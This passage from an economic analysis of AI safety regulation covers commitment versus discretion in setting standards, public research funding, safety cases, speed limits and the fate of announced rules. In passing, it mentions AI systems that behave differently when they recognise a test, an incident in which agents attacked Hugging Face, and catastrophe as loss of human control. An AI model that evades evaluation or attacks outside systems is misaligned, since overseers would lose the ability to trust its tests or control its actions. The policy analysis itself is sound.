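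Weber and Neuhoff (2010) also find that a government may tighten an emissions cap after successful research. The carbon price can then rise enough to reward private inventors, until the new technology becomes widespread.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the return the inventor can keep. Montgomery and Smith's conclusion fits basic safety research that developers publish and everyone uses, while Datta and Somanathan's fits a method that one company can keep secret or patent. It may matter for AI that the cost per use of a model released without a safeguard stays the same however many people use it, which is closer to Datta and Somanathan's case of dirty energy at constant cost. In that case, a tax gives the inventor no reward and a quota may give the inventor too much.

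Datta and Somanathan count public research as a subsidy if it makes private research cheaper, and they note that a subsidy takes effect immediately. A subsidy is therefore more attractive when nobody knows whether a future government will have any climate policy. Resources' *Inducing Innovation for Climate Change Mitigation* says that climate technology has little market value without a lasting and credible government commitment.

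### Adding public research to the worked example

Suppose a public laboratory does one unit of research and gives the result to the lone developer in the worked example. Under discretion, the standard is now 9 even if the developer does nothing. Its condition becomes

9 + k = 8 + 5k, which gives k = 0.25.

The developer now does a little research because it faces a stricter standard regardless. Under commitment, the regulator can promise a stricter standard because the developer starts with a better method.

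| | Discretion, no public research | Discretion, one public unit | Commitment, no public research | Commitment, one public unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's research | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Standard | 8 | 9.25 | 10 | 11.25 |
| Society's net gain, before paying for public research | 32 | 42.6 | 40 | 50.6 |

Public research encourages private research here, but it doesn't replace commitment, since the developer still does 2 fewer units under discretion. But if the public unit costs 2.5, as the developer's first unit would, discretion with public research gives society 40.1, slightly more than commitment without it. This supports Puller's suggestion of public funding for monopolies. If each unit of public money costs society 1.3, discretion with public research gives society 39.4 instead.

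The public laboratory lowers the developer's total bill by only about 0.6 under either timing, because the regulator responds with a stricter standard. Most of the benefit goes to the people the stricter standard protects, so developers have little reason to lobby for public safety research even when it is clearly worth the money.

### When public research replaces private research

The example assumes that the public laboratory leaves the developer with as many good ideas as before. If the laboratory takes the easiest discoveries, the developer's next unit costs as much as its second would have. Under commitment, the best standard to promise is still 10, and the developer does 1 unit of research instead of 2, which economists call crowding out. Total research doesn't change, but taxpayers pay the 2.5 that the developer would have paid.

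When the regulator keeps discretion over future standards, the developer does no research with or without the laboratory, so public research cannot crowd out private research. The laboratory's unit of research raises society's net gain from 32 to 38, after subtracting its cost. Crowding out is therefore a greater risk when a regulator has already given developers a strong reason to do research.

Public research can also reduce the developer's own research if safety researchers are scarce and public laboratories push up their pay. If this makes the developer's research 20 per cent more expensive, the developer does about 1.7 units instead of 2 under a promised standard of 10. One public unit therefore adds only about 0.7 units to the total.

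The effect on a company that sells safety methods depends on what it expected from the regulator. In the example with ten developers, the seller could charge each of them up to 70 under a strict standard. Suppose a public laboratory gives away a method that lets developers comply for 60 instead of 100. The seller's method would still lower that cost to 30, but the seller could now charge only 30 per developer, or 300 in total, so it won't spend 400 on research. Society loses nothing, because the research would have cost 400 and saved developers only a further 300.

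If the seller had expected the regulator to relax the standard, the free method could encourage research instead. The strict standard is worth 90 to the public for each developer and now costs at most 60 to meet, so the regulator would choose it without any promise. A seller whose research cost 200 could then earn 300, instead of the 50 it could previously expect. The free method makes the strict standard believable, just as the foreign technology in Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné's model made the government's threat believable.

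Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in AI safety research, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions competed for 60 British grants. That suggests many researchers would do more safety work if someone paid for it. But the number of applicants doesn't show how good the applications were, and some applicants may have planned to do the work anyway.

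Experienced staff seem harder to find. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that government struggles to recruit experts who could earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they would otherwise have done safety research for a developer, hiring them adds less safety research overall than expected from the institute's budget, although their results may reach more people.

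### What governments spend

Britain has the largest public programme. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan in 2025, of which the AI Security Institute received £240 million. Highways Magazine says the plan covers the four financial years from 2026–27. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government added £120 million in October 2026, but does not say over how many years.

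That £120 million was part of a package of about £600 million, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes as largely a defence against health and security threats from AI. Most of the package isn't safety research in the sense of making AI systems less likely to cause harm. The largest part, £165 million, goes to biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Another £130 million pays for cyber defence.

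The clearest example of public money for new safety methods is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the AI Security Institute. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients also get computing power. Some of the money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several foundations also support the fund. A developer that contributes to a shared fund pays for results its competitors can use, which it would have little reason to do if it cared only about its own compliance costs.

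The AI Security Institute has two smaller programmes. It awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. It also has a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit for each project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research in many fields, also supports the Alignment Project. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the 2025 review gave ARIA at least £1 billion for all its work, not only AI safety. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research support the project as well.

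The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government office that tests AI models and has much less funding. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A bill before the House of Representatives would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, though Mint's figures imply nearly nine times.

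These budgets are small beside those of the developers. At the exchange rate Reuters used, and with Anthropic's safety computing at the estimated $390 million to $540 million for the first half of 2026, the public programmes would cover the following:

| Programme | Amount | Days of Anthropic's safety computing |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, one year | $10 million | 3–5 |
| Alignment Project, first round | About $36 million | 12–17 |
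| UK AI Security Institute, one year | About $88 million | 30–41 |

The Anthropic figures exclude salaries and the public ones include them, so the real gap is wider. Other developers also do safety research. Governments spend much more on AI in general. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a far larger American pledge for using AI in science.

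The British institute spends much of its budget on testing, and the American centre spends most of its budget this way. Testing doesn't by itself make a standard cheaper to meet, so the public unit in the worked example is closer to the Alignment Project than to either body's whole budget. Testing can help a regulator see what developers have achieved, but a regulator with discretion can then respond more closely to their research, which strengthens the ratchet effect.

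Researchers also have to guess whether public funding will last. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round of Alignment Project grants, which Griffin expected to open that summer. The AI Security Institute later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university that had hired staff expecting the second round would have been in much the same position as a developer that prepared for a standard the regulator then postponed.

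## What a regulator can promise before the safety methods exist

The best argument against committing early to a safety standard is that the regulator has to describe the required result before anyone knows what is achievable, and precisely enough to enforce it. By contrast, a government can pay for research without specifying what the research should find.

A requirement that from 2029 every developer must catch 95 per cent of models that behave differently under test could fail in three ways. Research may show that nobody can build such a detector, and the regulator would then have to ban useful products or back down. A simple method may reach 95 per cent by 2027, so that developers need do nothing new to meet the standard, as happened with halogen bulbs. Or this kind of deception may prove minor compared with a danger that nobody had thought of in 2026, and developers will have spent three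 years on the wrong problem.

These mistakes aren't equally harmful. Suppose the regulator in the worked example knows only that research will either cost 3k²/2 or produce nothing, with equal chances, and the developer learns which before it starts. The best single standard to promise is 9.6, which gives society an expected net gain of 38.4, compared with 32 under discretion and 40 if the regulator could promise a different standard for each case. A promise can therefore still be useful when the regulator is very unsure whether research will work.

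Suppose research works as it did originally and costs 5k²/2, but half of what the standard measures has nothing to do with safety. The promised standard of 10 still costs the developer 40 but is now worth only 40, so society gains nothing. If the regulator had discovered the problem before setting the standard, it would have chosen 4, and society would have gained 8.

A regulator that doubts its own measure can promise something other than a fixed level:

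| Promise | What the regulator must observe | How a firm could comply without becoming safer | Reward for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | The level each developer reaches by the deadline | Train its model to do well on the test | Strong up to the level, none beyond it |
| Contingent rule | The level reached and whether the research worked | Hide a success to get the lenient version | Strong for a seller of methods, weak for a developer that must comply |
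| Required share of resources | How each developer uses its computing power and staff | Relabel other work, or fund projects that lead nowhere | Pays for effort, whatever the result |
| Procedure | The developer's argument and its evidence | Write a persuasive case from selected evidence | Depends on what reviewers demand |

### Conditions that don't punish success

A contingent rule addresses the fear that a standard will prove impossible to meet, because the regulator announces in advance what will happen if the research fails. Requate's menu of tax rates works this way. However, a developer that does its own research could get the lenient version of the rule by failing.

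With several developers, the regulator can avoid this by basing each developer's standard on what the others achieve. In the worked example, suppose each developer's standard is 8 plus the average research of its competitors. Its own research then has no effect on its standard, so it does 2 units of research and faces a standard of 10, as under commitment. The regulator doesn't have to guess the right level, but it must see everyone's research. The developers could also still agree to do no research, which would cut each one's cost from 40 to 32.

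*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a contingent rule for finished AI systems. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator either approves a wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

They prefer this to a tax because developers and regulators disagree about risk. Suppose a system would earn its developer 10, and society sees a 20 per cent chance that it will do harm worth 100. The developer thinks the chance is 5 per cent. If it must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 5 and releases the system, though society expects to lose 20. The regulator could prevent the release by more than doubling the charge. But a developer that shared society's view of the risk would then expect to pay over 40, and would withhold a system worth 30 that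 society would want. The regulator can't set the right charge without knowing what each developer believes, whereas under the two-stage rule it needs only the test results.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a similar but voluntary test. In their model, the chance of learning something depends on how many people use the system during the test, and the developer does no safety research. The rule therefore helps a regulator judge a product, but the model can't show whether developers would work harder to make it safe. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that behaviour during the test is informative, which is doubtful for AI systems that can recognise a test.

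### A threat that fades with progress

Under a contingent standard, a firm faces stricter regulation if its research succeeds. The random threat of regulation that Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné propose instead weakens as the firm reaches research milestones.

When Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, threatened to make carmakers take back the two million cars scrapped in the country each year, Volkswagen and others hurried to set up systems for dismantling them. Töpfer had first set a deadline of 1993, which the government missed.

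An example with made-up numbers shows how the scheme works. The research has two stages, each with an even chance of success in any year the firm works on it. The first stage costs 6 a year and the second costs 1. The firm gains 10 if it finishes before the standard arrives and loses 20 if the standard arrives first. The government values the standard at 10 if the firm is unprepared and 30 if it is prepared. The firm and the government both value a gain next year at 80 per cent of the same gain now.

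Once the firm has completed the first stage, it will finish the second without pressure, because the expected reward exceeds the cost. The government knows this and waits, since waiting is now worth 20 to it and imposing the standard only 10. Before completing the first stage, the firm would rather not start. The government therefore imposes the standard with a probability of one in six each year, which makes the firm indifferent between working and doing nothing. The firm works with a probability of one half.

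The threat is credible because the government loses nothing by carrying it out. In any year before the first success, there is a one in four chance that the firm will work and succeed, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (¼ × 20 + ¾ × 10) = 10, the same as imposing the standard immediately. If the firm stopped working, waiting would be worth 8, and the government would impose the standard at once.

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné report that if the second stage is also unprofitable for the firm, the threat weakens after the first success but doesn't disappear, though they leave out the proof. They compare the random timing to tax audits, which work because nobody knows who will be next.

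The regulator must verify milestones because a firm gains a lot by faking one. In the example, the first success raises the firm's expected position from −10 to 5, while a year of real work costs 6. For AI, a milestone such as "the detector works on last year's models" might be easier to check than a final level of safety. Even so, the threat is believable only if an unprepared developer can license a working method.

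### Promising an amount of research

The regulator could require each developer to spend a set share of its resources on safety research instead of specifying a result. Gan examines what a regulator loses by fixing that share before it knows how well the research works.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. A catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI, and safety research reduces its likelihood by building up knowledge:

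monthly risk = (risk from running the current model + risk from making it more capable) × e^(−knowledge)

Safety research starts with 5 per cent of the developer's computing power. Half of what the developer learns about safety at that share needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so that

learning per month, relative to the start = ½ + ½√(safety share ÷ 5 per cent).

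Nearly tripling the safety share, to 14.8 per cent, therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.

The regulator can take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models. The regulator may reduce the services customers would have received during the 18 months by at most 11.5 per cent, and may delay no capability by more than a year. In the main version of the model, taking the computing power from customers causes a smaller loss, and their share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent. Gan notes, however, that Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a larger research share than the model assumes, which would make capability research the better source.

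Gan starts from a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also runs the model with 25 per cent. The productivity of safety research is based on the same example, which puts the risk at 40 per cent if developers have to justify their systems' safety. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity so that such a pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. All the percentages are inputs to a scenario or consequences of those inputs, and Gan says they aren't estimates.

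To represent the regulator's ignorance, Gan writes 13 versions of how safety research might work. The regulator must choose one set of constant shares that stays within its limits in all of them. Gan compares the result in each version with the best constant shares a fully informed regulator could have chosen. These are some of the results when customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months:

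| How safety research works | Scenario risk at full speed | Scenario risk with the fixed shares | Extra risk from not knowing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 |
| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.0 |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
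| Also advances capability, and more computing power means faster learning | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing how well the safety research will work adds at most 0.28 percentage points, even with larger budgets. One reason is that the cost to customers and the delay don't depend on how well the research works, so the regulator knows in advance which shares fit its budget. This follows from the structure of the model. The other reason is that the best of those shares is nearly the same in every version. A regulator that learned that the research was only a quarter as productive would still spend its whole budget on it. This second reason is only a numerical finding for the versions tested.

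The loss from ignorance can be small even when the promise works poorly. In the second row, the risk barely falls, and the loss is zero only because no other affordable constant share would do better.

The result fails when safety work also makes models more capable. Gan assumes that, in this case, a unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. Customers get better models sooner, so the fixed shares harm them less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator that knew about this side effect would require more safety research. One that had to choose beforehand can't, because it would exceed its budget if the side effect didn't exist. In the model, learning whether the side effect exists would cut the largest loss from 5.9 points to zero, but learning whether safety research is weak wouldn't change it.

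Keeping the share of computing power devoted to safety constant itself adds risk. When the technology is known, the best constant share leaves a scenario risk of 57.7 per cent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and reduces it in steps leaves 51.0 per cent, because safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later.

The larger gap is the developer's motives, which Gan's model leaves out. Suppose the developer in the worked example must spend 10 on research, while the regulator keeps discretion over the standard. If the research yields 2 useful units, the standard is 10 and compliance costs 30. If it yields nothing, the standard is 8 and compliance costs 32. The developer gains only 2 from making the research useful, compared with 20 under a promised standard of 10. It would pass off commercial work as safety research if doing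 so earned it more than 2. A required share therefore works better alongside a promised standard than as a substitute for one.

### Promising a procedure

A regulator that can't specify a level or an amount of research can still specify how a developer must justify its decisions. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to safety-critical industries and say the debate about applying it to the most advanced AI is still new.

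This addresses the worry about aiming at the wrong thing better than a level does. If researchers discover a new danger in 2028, reviewers can ask about it in 2029 without a change in the law. The developer also chooses its own method, so the regulator doesn't have to predict which methods will work.

But the regulator has promised less. In the worked example, reviewers might accept a case if the developer has reached the best level that existing methods allow. That makes the standard 8 + k, and a lone developer does no research, as under any other form of discretion. If reviewers keep the standard at 10, the developer does 2 units of research. A procedure can avoid the ratchet effect only if reviewers don't demand more of a developer because its research has succeeded.

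A safety case does change who loses when knowledge is missing. In the first example, a developer without a detector lost nothing, because the regulator dropped a standard that would have cost too much. If the law forbids release until reviewers accept a safety case, the same developer can't sell its product. This gives it a strong reason to do research, provided that reviewers would really refuse, which depends on whether governments keep such promises.

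Reviewers must also be able to spot a weak argument. A developer knows its system better than reviewers do and can leave out tests that went badly. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring developers to register tests before running them and by paying for tests of its own. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), on how regulators learn under the European Union's AI Act, accepts that lawmakers can't remove all legal uncertainty beforehand but warns that this doesn't justify leaving requirements vague on purpose.

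The procedure can start before a model is finished. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as part of development. Events in 2026 made this more pressing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) justifies strengthening safeguards at every stage of training by citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities. A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the developer has to use tests of earlier models to argue about one that doesn't exist yet.

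In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Linking a developer's duties to capability helps avoid discouraging safety research, because finding a better safety method doesn't lead to stricter duties unless the method also makes the developer's models more capable. However, a developer might understate what a model can do to stay below the threshold for stricter duties.

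### The case for learning first

Some economists think society should learn more about AI before using it widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises economic growth but may prove disastrous. If it does, some industries that have already adopted it will be unable to give it up. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start with an even chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would cause its disaster at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 27 per cent.

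An industry should adopt the technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped:

gain from using it now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to go back × value lost if that happens

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the industries where the technology could do the least damage. It may need to be slower for a technology that would bring faster growth, because the technology's capacity for harm also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a regulator that can't set a separate tax for each industry can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough.

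However, their model assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses or researches the technology, which favours waiting. According to work by Joshua Gans that Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, faster adoption may be better if people learn mainly by using a technology and can stop using it when problems appear. And if the evidence has to come from developers' own safety research, as in the ratchet models, waiting can reduce it.

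Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a developer deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The model allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from harm. In the model, the regulator's best policy is a speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns.

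The developer may stay below the cap without penalty. If it does so even though it is keener than society to expand, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The cap therefore gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or wants.

The regulator doesn't need to commit to this policy in advance, because at every later date it will still want to apply the cap it would have announced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy with the same guarantee has this property when the technology can take only a finite number of scales. The regulator must measure scale, such as computing power or the number of users, which is easier than measuring safety.

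A speed limit also gives safety research more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe, at a rate that depends on time and falls as the technology's scale grows. The developer's research spending doesn't affect this rate, so the model can't show whether a speed limit encourages research. A speed limit plausibly would, because a developer could expand sooner if it convinced the regulator that its technology had become safer, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect.

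If a regulator used a speed limit to reward safety research, the developer would also have a reason to exaggerate its results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which studies similar limits on testing new technology, finds that the limits should move only when the regulator's own belief about safety changes. The regulator would therefore need enough staff and computing power to check the developer's results itself.

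## Whether announced AI safety rules have held

A promised standard affects research only if developers expect the regulator to keep the promise. By December 2026, governments and companies had announced enough AI safety rules to give some idea of how often they do, although several important ones had not yet come due:

| Rule | Main requirement | When it was to bind | Position in December 2026 |
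|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Dates unchanged |
| EU AI Act, standalone high-risk systems | Risk management, testing, human oversight | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 because standards, guidance and national authorities were late |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | The same | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 for the same reasons |
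| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Colorado's AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | February 2026 | Postponed to June 2026, then replaced in May with a weaker law |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board review | No dates at signing | Voluntary dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
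| Anthropic's promise to pause | Stop training if safeguards fall behind | From 2023, whenever the condition arose | Removed in February 2026, with competition and unclear tests among the reasons |

### Europe's postponed duties

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, education or border control, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

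The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as accuracy and robustness, and relies on technical standards to specify how companies can meet them. Those standards were late, as were the official guidance and the national authorities responsible for supervising companies. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date did not justify the extra cost of complying without them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, that companies should have the standards before the duties begin.

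The delay would be hold-up if companies had slowed the standards, or their own preparations, because they expected lawmakers to give way. They had some opportunity to slow the standards, since industry experts sit on the committees that write them. There was also lobbying over the law's content. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a much weaker source than the official text, reports that AI in machinery won an exemption after the German chancellor pressed for one. But companies didn't control how quickly governments set up their authorities, and those were late too. Administrative failure is the better explanation. In 2024, lawmakers chose a date without making sure that the standards and the authorities would exist by then.

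The effect on companies' expectations may be much the same either way. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained no advantage over those that had waited, and both have now seen a deadline postponed in the final week before it was due.

The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to qualify standalone high-risk systems for an exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Once the duties begin, a significant design change makes them apply in full, so a company whose research produces a safer design has a reason to keep selling the old one.

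In November 2025, the European Commission proposed something closer to a contingent rule, under which the duties would have started some months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law keeps only the fixed dates. This change is sensible because anyone able to delay the standards could otherwise have delayed the duties too. The law's preamble asks the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in time but doesn't oblige it to do so.

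### The European rules that held

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, affect frontier AI developers more than the delayed rules do. They have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not defer them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. The best-known delay in AI regulation therefore mostly concerns companies that build or sell particular applications. It is weak evidence that Europe will back down against the largest developers, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for too few months to give strong evidence that it won't.

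The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office is now also solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, impose fines and make a company's commitments legally binding during an investigation.

The European Union moved quickly on one new rule, which from December 2026 bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company whose system isn't designed for this can still break the law if such material is a foreseeable result and it hasn't taken adequate precautions. The EU considers precautions adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the risk.

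When one developer invents a better filter, a state-of-the-art requirement becomes stricter for every developer, including the inventor, without any regulator having to change it. If there are many developers, the inventor has little influence on the standard, and it may even gain if its rivals find the better filter expensive. A developer far ahead of the rest would have more reason to keep its filter secret.

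### State laws and the federal threat to them

The main US laws for frontier AI developers are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require these developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires audits, starting in 2028.

Colorado rewrote its earlier and broader law after xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, but before any judge had ruled. The replacement, signed in May 2026, relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

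Utah's proposed law, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, never passed. In February 2026 the White House told a state Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

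The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws:

- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
- In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding.
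- In June 2026, a House draft proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation.
- Later that month, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

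By late November, none of these attempts had become law. That month, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed letting states keep laws stricter than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses.

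The prospect of a federal override can weaken a state's promise. If a state promises the lone developer in the worked example a standard of 10, but the developer sees an even chance that federal law will replace it with 6, the developer does 1.6 units of research instead of 2. With an even chance of no standard at all, it does 1 unit. A federal minimum of 6 would not reduce research, because the state's standard of 10 would still apply.

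The dispute over the president's order resembles Kleit's model, in which a firm doesn't know whether the executive has the power to grant relief. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel state laws. The order should have little effect on developers' plans if they agree with him, but if they aren't sure, they may prepare less even if the courts eventually reject it.

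*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a single national approach and said that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller companies. Fiefia replied that a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". Developers might also be more likely to believe that a national standard would last, because no higher government could override it. This supports Schruers's case only if Congress passes a standard when it removes those of the states.

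### The White House accord

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary accord of September 2026 as a one-page document that calls for each of its six signatories to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, and outside scrutiny.

The companies did not set dates until December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The dates make broken promises easier to notice, but the accord has no legal penalty for them. It also lets the companies choose their own standards, so a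 company could keep every promise without becoming safer.

### Anthropic's promise to itself

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy linked dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to safeguards the company had to have in place. It defined the safeguards for the next level of capability in detail and left those for later levels mostly open. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's key provision, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

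Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could make only a weak case for other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not meet the requirements for the most capable models by itself. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND found that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

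This looks like time inconsistency in a company's own rule. In 2023 the promise required no pause and brought immediate benefits. It put pressure on staff to build safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. By 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Keeping the promise could then have meant pausing, possibly for years, while competitors continued.

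Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, disagrees with this interpretation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. He says Anthropic revised the policy mainly because it had learned about flaws in the design. The difference matters because a time-inconsistent plan breaks down even if nobody learns anything new. The problem with the tests does seem to have been new. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later, despite a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

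Competition was already a known possibility, however. METR, the research organisation that developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, suggested in 2023 that a company might continue if others rushed ahead. Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments in that situation, so the policy was never a commitment as the economic models define one. Many people thought it was, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

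He also describes a side effect that the models mostly leave out. If Anthropic had declared that an AI system had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. A strict promise can therefore distort the evaluations it depends on, especially when the company bound by the promise also does the evaluating.

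The new policy replaces Anthropic's commitment to pause with published safety goals, which the company will grade in public, and with risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic may still choose to pause.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. This loss of trust matters beyond Anthropic because, in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer's credible promise leads its competitors to slow down. A developer whose last promise lapsed will find it harder to have that effect.

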